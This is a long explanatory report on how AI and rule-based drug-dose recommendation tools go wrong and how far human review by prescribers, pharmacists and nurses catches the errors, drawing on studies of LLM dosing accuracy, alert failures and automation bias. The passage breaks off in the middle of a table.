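# AI Drug-Dose Recommendations and the Human Check: How Errors Pass Review, and What Happens When Staffing Drops

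## Which tools recommend drug doses, and who checks them?

Hospitals and clinics use software to choose, calculate and check drug doses. This software is a form of clinical decision support (CDS), which gives clinicians patient-specific advice, warnings or calculations when they make a decision. Any CDS that proposes, calculates or pre-fills a dose is a dose-recommending tool, whether it uses fixed rules, a statistical model or a large language model (LLM). An LLM, a model trained on text that answers questions in prose, can give a dose that is plausible but wrong. The usual safeguard against a wrong dose from any of these tools is a doctor, pharmacist or nurse who notices it.

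A wrong dose is one kind of medication error, which the World Health Organization defines as any preventable event that may lead to inappropriate medication use or patient harm (cited in *Patient safety incident reports related to traditional Japanese Kampo medicines*). England has an estimated 237 million medication errors a year, about 66 million of them clinically significant, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Clinical decision support tools in pharmacy practice*. These totals include every kind of medication error, whether or not software was involved.

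### From order to patient

A dose starts as an order, in which a prescriber specifies the drug, dose, route and frequency for a patient. The staff in *Medication Errors in a Swiss Cardiovascular Surgery Department* worked in five steps: ordering, transcribing, preparing, administering and monitoring. Doctors on that ward wrote orders by hand, and nurses copied them into a second chart. Where prescribers type their orders, most of this copying is unnecessary, and in many hospitals a pharmacist reviews the order at about that point.

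The prescriber knows most about why the patient needs the drug, and can stop a wrong dose by not signing the order. Next comes order verification, in which a pharmacist reviews the order before the pharmacy releases the drug. The pharmacist has the order, the patient's age and recorded weight, the laboratory results and the list of other drugs, but usually doesn't see the patient. According to Pharmacy Times' *The Safety Net* (2026), a pharmacist who receives an alert must respond before continuing with the prescription, judging whether the warning matters for this patient and, if it does, contacting the prescriber with a specific alternative. Hospital pharmacists can often make some changes themselves, such as adjusting a dose for poor kidney function, under a standing agreement with the doctors.

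The person who dispenses the drug then compares the product with the label, but can no longer see the reasoning behind the dose. The nurse who gives the drug can see the patient, unlike the pharmacist, and can withhold the dose. On the Swiss ward, a nurse who found an ordering error had to clarify it with the physician. Monitoring (watching for effects, measuring blood levels) happens after a dose is given, so it can stop only the next one. Outside hospital there may be no nurse, and a parent measures out the medicine at home after a conversation at the pharmacy counter.

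Staff are least likely to catch an error before it reaches the patient when it happens during administration, according to *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, presumably because so few steps follow. In the paper's incident register, wrong dose was the most common error in both prescribing and administration.

It is unclear how often later steps catch a bad order. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* covers 60 errors with injected or infused cancer drugs. Of these, 25 began when a doctor prescribed or transcribed, and 18 of those 25 were doses that were too high. All 25 reached the patient, and staff learned of them from an adverse reaction or because a professional or the patient noticed later. Nurses did stop some of the errors that began in the pharmacy. These figures probably understate how often checks work, because an order that a pharmacist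 corrects by phone may never become an incident report.

How much a check of this kind can do depends on its coverage and its catch rate. Coverage is the share of orders that a qualified person reviews before the patient receives the drug. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations, among those reviewed, that the reviewer stops or corrects. If wrong orders are as likely as any others to be reviewed, multiplying the two gives the share of wrong orders that the check catches. In an invented example, pharmacists review 80 of every 100 orders and catch half of the wrong ones they see, so 40 of every 100 wrong orders are caught and 60 continue towards the patient. Gaps in review are most dangerous for high-alert drugs, such as insulin, opioids or anticoagulants, which are especially likely to cause serious harm when used wrongly.

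### Four kinds of tool

Prescribing systems include alerts and pre-filled defaults. An alert compares the dose someone has entered with a stored limit. The Pharmaceutical Journal gives a real case of a child with kidney disease and Fanconi syndrome, in which the kidneys lose salts into the urine. When the child was prescribed slow-release potassium chloride, the system displayed a high-severity warning that the daily dose and frequency were above the maximum. The order did exceed both limits, but it was correct because the child was constantly losing potassium and a specialist had planned the replacement. The standard thresholds did not account for this, so someone had to review and justify the order.

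A system can propose a dose through a default, a usual amount entered in the field in advance that stands unless the prescriber changes it. The prescriber still has to sign the order, just as somebody usually has to respond to an alert, but people can do either without thinking about the number.

Calculators propose a dose from a formula and a few facts about the patient. UpToDate, a medical reference work that many hospitals subscribe to, includes calculators for drug dosing. The simplest kind multiplies body weight by an amount per kilogram. For drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, a calculator may first estimate kidney function. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, a common one for adults, gives creatinine clearance in millilitres per minute as

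(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL),

times 0.85 for women, and a low result calls for a smaller or less frequent dose. Other programs start from a measured blood level of the drug and work out what to give next. In both the weight-based sum and the kidney formula, an error in the weight passes straight through: double the weight and the result doubles. With a stand-alone calculator, a clinician has to copy the answer into the order. If the calculator is part of the prescribing system it may fill the field itself, and the prescriber's signature is then the only human act before the pharmacist's review.

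Learned dosing models also propose doses, but nobody can check their calculations by hand. The AI Clinician is a research system for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers built it with reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates from recorded cases which action tends to lead to a better outcome for a patient in a given state. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, report that it was trained on 17,083 patients from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care admissions between 2001 and 2012. A doctor decides whether to follow each suggestion, but in their experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, the suggestions shifted the doses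 the doctors chose. A pharmacist can show that a dose is wrong when the rule is 15 mg per kilogram, but sepsis has no agreed right dose, so a reviewer who disagrees with the AI Clinician can often say only that they would have done something else.

Clinicians can ask LLM answer services to propose a dose or check one. The most prominent in the United States is OpenEvidence, which is free to verified health professionals. Bagla, Hanna and colleagues describe its method, retrieval-augmented generation, in *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*. The system searches a collection of journals and guidelines, and the LLM combines the results with what it learned in training. The answer comes with references, but it is not an order, so a person has to read it and enter a dose. The company's legal notice states that the service is no substitute for professional judgement, according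 to Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), which cites NBC News. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that researchers found a dangerously high dose among the service's answers.

In March 2026, the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York announced that they would add OpenEvidence to the electronic record for doctors, nurses and pharmacists (Exame, *OpenEvidence*, 2026). Pharmacists already use such services for drug information (Pharmacy Times, *AI and Drug Information*, 2026). A pharmacist could therefore check an order by asking the same tool the same question as the prescriber, and matching answers would be little evidence that the dose is right.

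### A child who weighs 44 pounds

For example, a child who weighs 20 kg and is due a drug at 15 mg per kilogram should get 15 × 20 = 300 mg. If the scale shows 44 pounds and someone types 44 into a field meant for kilograms, the calculator returns 15 × 44 = 660 mg. That is 2.2 times the intended dose, or 33 mg per kilogram of the child's actual weight.

The multiplication is correct, which makes the mistake hard to spot later. A rule that checks the dose per kilogram divides 660 mg by the recorded 44 kg, gets 15 mg/kg, and produces no alert. A fixed adult ceiling of, say, 1,000 mg would not trigger one either. An age-based limit would catch the mistake, as would a warning that 44 kg is improbable for a child of about six.

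| Who | What they have in front of them | What could give the error away |
|---|---|---|
| Person who weighs the child | The scale and the weight field | Pounds on one, kilograms on the other |
| Prescriber | The child, the record, the proposed 660 mg | A small child with the weight of a twelve-year-old; an earlier weight in the record; the sum 15 × 20 |
| Pharmacist | The order, the age, the recorded weight | 44 kg beside an age of six, or beside the weight at the last visit |
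| Person who dispenses | The label and the product | An unusually large amount for a young child, if the label shows the age |
| Nurse | The child, the drug, the order | The size of the child against the amount in the syringe |
| Nurse or parent, afterwards | The child's condition | Unexpected effects; only the next dose is still preventable |

The pharmacist and the nurse could both check carefully and still miss the error. The pharmacist who redoes the calculation from the record gets 660 mg again. The nurse who compares patient, drug, dose, route and time with the order finds that the 660 mg in the syringe matches the 660 mg on the screen. To catch the error, somebody has to question the recorded weight, and the people who can see the child are most likely to do that. A parent who remembers a smaller amount last time might be as good a safeguard as anyone.

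Automation bias is often confused with automation complacency. Automation bias means using a tool's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of the evidence. In the same child's case, the prescriber shows it by accepting the 660 mg in the field without asking what the child weighs. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. A pharmacist who used to compare weight with age, but stopped because the calculator has been right for months, is complacent even on days when every dose is correct.

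A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice, as when the prescriber signs for 660 mg. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when the pharmacist sees no alert and releases the drug. Typing pounds for kilograms is an ordinary data-entry mistake and belongs to neither category. The pharmacist who multiplies 15 by 44 by hand does not quite show automation bias either, because the calculation was done independently, though with the wrong weight.

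Writers use the term "automation bias" loosely. The Pharmaceutical Journal uses it for treating a missing alert as proof that a prescription is safe, which leads to omission errors. A French-language blog post on medical AI, *OpenEvidence* (2026), uses it for following the machine even when it is wrong, which is closer to a commission error.

### How many clinicians ask AI about drugs

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often clinicians ask an AI system for a dose. The closest evidence is a study of OpenEvidence, published in the medical journal JAMA on 15 October 2026, which covers 271 million queries from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, monthly active users grew from 355 to 703,265. The researchers used an LLM to sort the queries by purpose, according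 to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' queries and diagnosis 13.9%.

Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026) reports that treatment questions included which drug to choose, how to adjust its dose and whether it was safe. The study also had a category for medication information, so dose questions may well be split between the two, and the 33.1% is not a firm upper limit on their share. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, though it did not fund the work. The publisher also has an interest, because the JAMA Network licenses its articles to the platform, according to the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

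The share of queries outside the doctor's own specialty ranged from 35% among oncologists and haematologists to 88% among emergency physicians, and these queries tended to be about diseases and medications. This may weaken the human check, because doctors have less knowledge with which to judge a proposed dose outside their specialty.

Surveys cover AI use more broadly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February, over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, probably the listed use closest to a dose question. The association publishes the JAMA journals, so it shares their interest in OpenEvidence. Doximity, a professional network for doctors that competes with OpenEvidence, surveyed 3,151 of its members and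 found 63% using AI in January 2026, according to TechTarget's *Survey*; 35% used it for literature searches. Wolters Kluwer, which sells UpToDate, reported in *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses said they used generative AI every day in 2026.

OpenEvidence's claims about its usage are hard to reconcile. The American Medical Association relays a company estimate that 40% of US doctors use the tool daily, while OpenEvidence (2026) claimed in a March press release that a majority use it daily. According to Exame, the company claims on its website that 65% of US doctors use the tool, but doesn't specify how often. The company depends on advertising and expects 400 to 500 million dollars from it this year, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. OpenEvidence therefore has a strong incentive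 to report a large audience.

In a much smaller but more detailed study, Bagla and colleagues surveyed the hospitalists (clinicians who look after inpatients) at one large teaching hospital in Atlanta in August and September 2025, and 54 of 70 replied. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool, but 36 of the 54 used one in clinical work. Of those 36, 28 used OpenEvidence, and 31 used AI to decide on management or testing. Most did so in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters. Only six respondents worked nights, and four of them used AI, the same two-thirds as on the day shift.

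## How do these tools get a dose wrong, and how often?

A dose-recommending tool can go wrong because it was given incorrect information about the patient, its rule or arithmetic is faulty, it drew on a source that doesn't apply, or it learned a misleading pattern from old records. The cause affects who can notice the error. A pharmacist who repeats the calculation will find an arithmetic error but not a wrong weight, as with the 20 kg child whose weight was entered as pounds. Nobody seems to know how often each kind of failure happens in ordinary practice. Researchers have measured error rates for LLMs on narrow tasks, often with invented patients and models that have since been replaced.

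### Wrong or outdated facts about the patient

Kidney function is an easy input to get wrong because it can change overnight. A hypothetical 70-year-old man weighs 72 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates his creatinine clearance at (140 − 70) × 72 ÷ (72 × 1.0) = 70 mL/min. If his kidneys begin to fail and his creatinine is 2.0 the next morning, the estimate halves to 35. A calculator that still uses the previous day's value will propose a dose for kidneys that work twice as well as his. If the kidneys clear the drug, each dose adds to what remains of the last one.

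Using the newest creatinine result solves only part of the problem. Creatinine takes a day or more to build up after the kidneys slow down, so the formula overestimates clearance while kidney function is getting worse. A pharmacist who checks the order against the latest lab value will find that they match. The pharmacist might suspect a problem from the trend over several days, or if a nurse mentions that the patient is passing very little urine.

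Some unit errors are so large that people notice them. British laboratories report creatinine in µmol/L, and 1.0 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L. Someone who types 88 into the formula above gets a clearance below 1 mL/min, which few clinicians would believe of a patient who seemed well the day before. Confusing pounds with kilograms is in one way more dangerous, because about twice one patient's dose is often a normal dose for another.

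The list of a patient's other drugs is also an input, and it can be wrong. *Uncovering a Health Record Error With a Nationwide Impact*, from Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, describes a clinical pharmacist on a ward round who became suspicious because a patient's list included ticagrelor and atorvastatin, two drugs for preventing strokes and heart attacks, but no diagnosis explained them. She confirmed that the patient took neither and had them removed so that nobody would prescribe them at discharge. The next day she found a second inpatient whose list wrongly included three blood pressure drugs and a contraceptive. These errors were about which drugs the patients took, but software that lowers one drug's dose because of an interaction with another depends on the same list. A simple dose limit would have missed the problem, since each drug could be listed at an ordinary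 dose.

### Outdated rules, and alerts that stop without warning

Rule-based software applies whatever limits and conversion factors someone has entered, so it can give an outdated answer even when the program works correctly. Opioid totals are an example. To add different opioids together, clinicians convert each one to morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of oral morphine with roughly the same effect. The State of Utah's *Calculating total daily dose of opioids for safer dosage* lists factors for methadone that rise with the daily dose: 4 up to 20 mg, 8 from 21 to 40 mg, 10 from 41 to 60 mg and 12 above that. A patient on 60 mg a day therefore counts as 600 MME. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced this sliding scale with a single factor of 4.7 in its 2022 opioid guideline, which puts the same patient at 282 MME.

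Two hospitals with different tables in their software could calculate MME totals for this patient that differ by a factor of more than two, even if both multiplied correctly. The older table is more cautious for an alert about high opioid use, but using it to work out how much morphine should replace the methadone would lead to a serious overdose. The State of Utah warns against using MME totals for that purpose, but a reader can't tell from the number 600 alone which purpose it suits.

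Alerts can also stop working, which is harder to notice than a wrong number because nothing appears on the screen. An alert about a particular drug usually searches patient records for that drug's internal code. If someone changes the code in one system but not in the alert, the alert finds no patients on the drug and never appears. Adam Wright and colleagues described such a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016). An alert reminding doctors to test thyroid function in patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid, stopped working when the drug's code changed in another system. Wright's team also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Of those who replied, 93% had seen decision support malfunction at least once, and two-thirds had malfunctions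 at least once a year.

The amiodarone alert concerned monitoring, but a dose limit can fail in the same way. A similar gap exists when nobody has entered a limit for a new drug. In both cases, the pharmacist sees an order with no warning, which looks exactly like an order that has passed the check. Anyone who relies on the warning will make an omission error. The survey is ten years old and covers only those who chose to reply, so its percentages are a rough guide at best.

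### Conversions with several steps

Opioid rotation, in which a doctor switches a patient from one opioid to another, requires several calculations in a row. AHRQ PSNet's *Miscalculated Risk*, published on the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses the example of a patient who has needed 54 mg of intravenous morphine in 24 hours and is about to go home on oxycodone tablets. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

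1. Convert with the table. About 20 mg of oral oxycodone replaces 10 mg of intravenous morphine, so 54 × 2 = 108 mg a day.
2. Reduce the result by 25% to 50%, which leaves 54 to 81 mg. Tolerance to one opioid carries over only partly to another, so the full equivalent could be too strong.
3. Divide it into single doses. With one dose every four hours, that is 9 to 13.5 mg each time.
4. Work out an extra dose for breakthrough pain, up to 20% of the daily total, or about 11 to 16 mg.

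Each step can go wrong in a different way. Someone who reads the ratio backwards gets 27 mg a day at the first step, a quarter of the right figure, and leaves the patient in pain. Someone who forgets the reduction gives 108 mg to a patient who may have needed 54. Using the table for oral morphine would also give a wrong answer, because swallowed morphine is weaker than injected morphine. None of these totals is absurd for oxycodone, so a reviewer must know the starting dose and repeat the steps to find the mistake. Fentanyl patches add another source of error, because their strength is given in micrograms per hour, while most other opioid doses are in milligrams per day.

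Marton, Corpman and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, tested thirteen commercial LLMs on converting doses between opioids. They wrote fictional cases of patients who needed a different opioid, and described each case in four different wordings. Then they tested pairs of opioids directly, with random doses equivalent to 5 to 120 mg of morphine a day. They used a tight standard of accuracy, 0.85 to 1.15 times the reference dose, and a broad one, 0.6 to 1.7 times. If the reference dose is 60 mg, the tight range is 51 to 69 mg and the broad range is 36 to 102 mg. The broad standard is very lenient, since many clinicians would be unhappy with 100 mg in place of 60.

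Without help, the models generally had low accuracy in the tight range. For a given pair of opioids, each model tended to repeat a similar wrong ratio, though the ratios varied widely between models and between pairs. This pattern is more like using an incorrect conversion table than making arithmetic mistakes, so a clinician who asks the same model twice may get the same wrong answer and feel reassured by it.

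In the fictional cases, differences in wording accounted for 76% of the variation among answers to the same case, so two doctors could describe one patient accurately and still get different doses. When Marton and colleagues added reference tables and explanations of the units to the prompt, accuracy improved significantly. More than half of the models then put a high proportion of their morphine-equivalent conversions in the tight range, but a sizeable minority still did not. Marton and colleagues posted the work as a preprint in May 2026. In October, the manuscript was under consideration at a journal but had not been peer reviewed.

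Any such test is hard to score because published dose conversions disagree. *Supporting clinical guidelines for opioid conversion to methadone and tapering* collected published ratios for switching critically ill children to methadone, and found a 26-fold spread for fentanyl and an 8-fold spread for morphine. One scheme replaces 1 mg of intravenous fentanyl with 2.5 mg of oral methadone, and another with 26 mg. A model that followed either could fail a test built on the other. Clinicians also disagree about adult conversions, though these are presumably more settled. In *Barriers to Safe Opioid Prescribing in Al-Ahsa Hospitals*, a set of interviews in Saudi Arabia, a pharmacist recalled asking three doctors to convert the same patch to oral morphine and getting three different answers. Staff there took their conversion tables from textbooks, phone apps or memory. Pharmacists stopped some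 conversion errors, but only when they happened to review the order, so low coverage limited what they could catch.

Part of an LLM's measured error may reflect disagreement among the references it learned from. This may explain why supplying one agreed table helped, but it doesn't make the dose any safer for the patient.

### Sources that do not fit the question

Services such as OpenEvidence give the LLM published sources, which should prevent many wrong answers of this kind, but they can retrieve the wrong sources. This type of search tends to favour passages whose wording or meaning resembles the question, and the closest match may be an old paper or one about a different group of patients. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* advises clinicians to be wary if an answer cites papers from 2011 and nothing from the last two years. It also advises them to distrust an unhedged answer on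 a subject they know is contested, because the search may have missed the debate.

The second weak point is the step where the LLM turns the retrieved text into an answer. It can cite a real source for a claim that the source doesn't support. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* gives an example from emergency care, not drug dosing. A model recommended a starting energy of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the chest in one direction, but cited a source that discussed only biphasic devices, which send current in both directions and use less energy. An equivalent drug error would be to recommend a dose for a slow-release tablet and cite a paper about the ordinary tablet.

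The University of Wisconsin–Madison study found both a dangerously high dose and misused research in OpenEvidence's answers. Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches at the university's pharmacy school, and her colleagues published the study in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. The school reports that the tool made mistakes in dosing recommendations for a heart medication. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply to the question.

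These two failures call for different checks. A pharmacist can compare a heart drug's dose with the product label or a standard reference in a minute or so. To find out whether a cited study applies to the patient, someone has to open it and see whom the researchers treated. A clinician using the tool to save time is unlikely to do that for every citation. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools alongside other resources.

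WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin health library group, describes a team that reviewed the literature on OpenEvidence and also asked the tool pharmacotherapy questions. According to the notice, earlier research had largely overlooked errors in summarising sources. Examples of this kind show that the errors happen, but a hospital can't use them to estimate whether to expect one in every 20 answers or one in every 2,000.

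The version tested is also no longer the newest. The notice about the paper dates from 15 June 2026, and *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the company released three new models for clinicians in September. The company's Darwin model scored 100% on the benchmark, MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. The new models may well make fewer dosing errors, but the MedQA score is weak evidence of that. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, whereas a clinician asking about a dose may leave out the patient's kidney function.

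OpenEvidence has also added a feature that grades the papers behind an answer. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reports that the feature rates each paper for quality, certainty and relevance, then grades it from A, for rigorous systematic reviews, to D, which can mean animal data. A relevance rating might have flagged the miscarriage research. Grading would help less when the LLM misquotes a good paper, because the paper could earn an A even though the dose in the answer is wrong.

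### Misleading lessons from past treatment

Learned dosing models can go wrong even when the data are accurate and the computation is sound, because doctors choose doses based on how sick patients are. They give more of a vasopressor to patients whose blood pressure is collapsing, and those patients are more likely to die whatever the dose. A program that compares doses with outcomes may attribute the deaths to the high dose. Statisticians call this confounding by indication. The figures below are invented to show how it works.

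| Patients | High dose: deaths | Low dose: deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All | 34 of 100 (34%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

The high dose is better for both the very ill and the less ill, but it looks considerably worse in the combined figures because most of the very ill patients received it. A model can correct for this if its data include how ill each patient was. But doctors often act on things that are never recorded, such as how grey a patient looks, and the model can't correct for those.

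The AI Clinician, the research system for sepsis, learned from this kind of record. Its developers rewarded it according to whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, so its rating of a dose depended on an outcome up to three months later. The developers describe the first version as a proof of concept, and nobody appears to have documented a patient being harmed because the system had learned a false link.

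Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) looked for decisions that almost any specialist would consider dangerous. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four, two where the dose is too low and two where it is too high. They then counted how often doctors had made each decision in the MIMIC-III records, and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended it for the same patients at the same moments.

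| Patient's condition | Decision counted as unsafe | Times the condition arose | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 mm Hg | Vasopressor at the maximum dose, above 0.65 µg/kg per minute | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
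| Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough and much-criticised guide to whether a patient needs more fluid. Specialists disagree on where low or high blood pressure begins, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs. The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the doctors in three of the four situations. In the other, giving no fluid to patients with low blood pressure and low venous pressure, the difference was not statistically significant.

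Across 984,269 recorded decision points, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%) and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079 (2.0%). The researchers then trained a new version with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure chosen by trial and error. It made 18,929 (1.9%), 12% fewer than the doctors. The change was modest and expected, because the researchers penalised the same four kinds of decision that they later counted, and they counted them in the training data.

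The doctors' figures also need some caution. More than half of their decisions about very low blood pressure counted as unsafe, so either intensive care was alarmingly bad or the definition included decisions that weren't mistakes. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise relatively well. Some patients with high blood pressure may also have had a reason for it, such as a head injury.

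The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that the AI Clinician recommended certain extreme doses slightly less often than doctors had given them. A dose could be badly wrong for a patient without meeting any of the four definitions, and no patient in the analysis received a dose because the system had recommended it. If the system had been in use, doctors would still have had to refuse more than 20,000 unsafe recommendations.

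### Error rates in tests of language models

The most detailed test of LLMs on whole drug regimens used models that are now very old. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* appeared in November 2025, but the researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude-2 and Llama-2-70b in autumn 2023. Critical care clinicians wrote eight cases of intensive care patients, with histories, laboratory results and current drugs. They gave each model one case with an agreed drug list, then asked it to update the drug list for each of the other seven in the same format. Seven specialist pharmacists, who did not know which model had produced which list, decided whether to continue or stop each drug and whether the list contained anything life-threatening.

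| Model (tested in 2023) | Average share of drugs the pharmacists would continue | Reviews that reported a life-threatening recommendation | Cases with at least one such report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.3% | 8 of 49 (16.3%) | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7% | 19 of 49 (38.8%) | 7 of 7 |
| Llama-2-70b | 55.0% | 14 of 49 (28.6%) | 6 of 7 |
| Claude-2 | 54.6% | 28 of 49 (57.1%) | 7 of 7 |

Seven pharmacists each reviewed the same seven GPT-4 lists, and 16.3% is the share of those 49 reviews, not of the lists, that reported a life-threatening recommendation. Those eight reviews covered three lists. The other 13 reviews of the same three lists didn't report one, even though the specialists were explicitly asked about life-threatening recommendations, which is a little worrying for anyone who relies on a single reviewer.

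The pharmacists also found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 medication errors per list, depending on the model. Most were fairly mild. For GPT-4, the typical pharmacist marked 19 drugs across the seven cases as treatment that could be improved, such as a twice-daily tablet where a once-daily one would do, and seven as lacking a reason. The median number of overt errors was one. All these figures cover the choice of drug as well as the dose, and the leading companies have since replaced these models several times.

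More recent tests cover smaller tasks. In one published in March 2026 and described by Pharmacy Times, Surbaugh and Moeller asked four tools how to start long-acting antipsychotic injections and what to do after a missed one. OpenEvidence was right 95% of the time and ChatGPT 40%, with Microsoft Copilot Chat and Perplexity in between. Most errors concerned missed injections, where the answer depends on the product and on how late the patient is.

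OpenEvidence's 95% reflects a single wrong answer, so the researchers presumably asked about 20 questions. One error in about 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 25%. The gap between OpenEvidence and ChatGPT is too large to be luck, but the 95% is weak evidence of how safe OpenEvidence would be over thousands of questions.

A second 2026 test, by Ipema and colleagues, compared five chatbots with pharmacists who specialise in drug information. Three pharmacists scored the chatbots' answers to 30 questions on a 25-point scale for completeness, accuracy, evidence, appropriateness and relevance. OpenEvidence scored highest of the chatbots, averaging 17.82, and ChatGPT scored 15.72. Pharmacy Times reports that every chatbot scored significantly below the pharmacists. Incomplete answers lose points even when they contain nothing dangerous, so the scores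 don't measure how often the chatbots got a dose wrong.

Hughes (2026) reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that Doximity published its own comparison in October 2026. The company found that general-purpose AI models made many dosing errors, some of them dangerous, and that its new dose-verification tool did better. Doximity sells that tool and chose what to test. Even an honest choice of questions could favor the tool, because the company built it around the questions it considers important. The finding that general models make dosing errors is easier to accept, since independent researchers have found the same, but someone else needs to test the size of Doximity's lead.

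Specialised medical tools may not always be better than general-purpose models. A study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, could outperform OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on several medical benchmarks, according to TechTarget. OpenEvidence replied that the benchmarks were unsuitable for judging clinical decision support. It also accused the researchers of having a conflict of interest and paying too little attention to data contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data. The benchmarks covered medicine in general, so they don't show which tool is better at recommending doses. Independent dosing results for named models released in 2026 are hard to find, so a hospital choosing a tool now would probably have to run its own test.

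### Fewer errors on average

Despite these failures, hospitals seem to make fewer medication errors when their ordering systems include CDS. The main US review of the evidence, AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, covers 33 publications from 2015 to April 2023, 27 of them systematic reviews. AHRQ found moderately strong evidence that order entry with CDS is associated with fewer medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents adverse drug events (injuries from drugs). It also found moderate evidence that improved or better-targeted CDS reduced both.

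The weaker result for injuries is not surprising. Many medication errors harm no one, so a system can prevent a lot of them with only a small effect on injuries, and a study needs many more patients to detect a small effect. Correct doses also cause some injuries, and no dose check will prevent those.

The same review lists overdependence on alerts, inappropriate overrides and errors caused by CDS among the unintended effects. CDS can introduce new errors and still reduce the total if it prevents more than it causes. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 orders are wrong without CDS. The software prevents 30 of those errors, perhaps by ending the misreading of handwriting and warning about doses above the limit, but adds five through bad defaults and outdated tables. The total falls by half, from 50 to 25, but five of those 25 orders would have been correct on paper.

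Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are. Preventing thirty late doses of a vitamin would not justify causing five overdoses of insulin. AHRQ could not confidently estimate the net benefit because researchers generally measured benefits and harms in different studies and settings. It recommends measuring both in the same setting.

The average comes from a review of medication alerts for adults in the United States, which excluded children because weight-based prescribing makes their care different. It is not evidence that an LLM answer service reduces errors. Results may not transfer easily even between older systems. One early randomised trial found a 55% reduction in errors that nobody had intercepted, but AHRQ notes that enthusiasts often built early systems and adjusted them for their own hospitals. Most hospitals now buy CDS from a vendor, with less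 tailoring to local needs.

A software error can also repeat across many patients, whereas an unclear handwritten dose usually endangers only one. A wrong factor in a dosing table affects every patient for whom the system uses it until somebody finds the mistake. If the drug is uncommon, the hospital's overall error rate might hardly change even though nearly everyone who receives that drug gets the wrong dose.

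## How often do doctors and pharmacists catch a wrong recommendation?

The catch rate is hard to measure in a working hospital because nobody has a list of the wrong orders that got through. Researchers instead plant errors in a simulation and count how many the participants stop. These counts are exact, but the patients are invented and the participants know they are being studied. In these simulations, participants caught from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of the software's errors.

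### Software that checks an order

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 Australian medical students a simulated prescribing system and nine invented patients. The students were in the last two years of their degree and would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. For each patient, they read a short history and prescribed from a list of three or eight drugs. One drug on every list was a mistake, such as a wrong dose or a drug that would interact badly with another. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine mistakes as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

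Every student did three cases without alerts, three with alerts that worked and three with alerts that failed. Working alerts warned only about the real mistake, while failing alerts missed it and warned about a safe drug instead. The students could open a standard drug reference at any point. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always double-check.

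| Alerts | Scenarios analysed | Real mistakes missed | Catch rate | Wrong doses among the missed mistakes |
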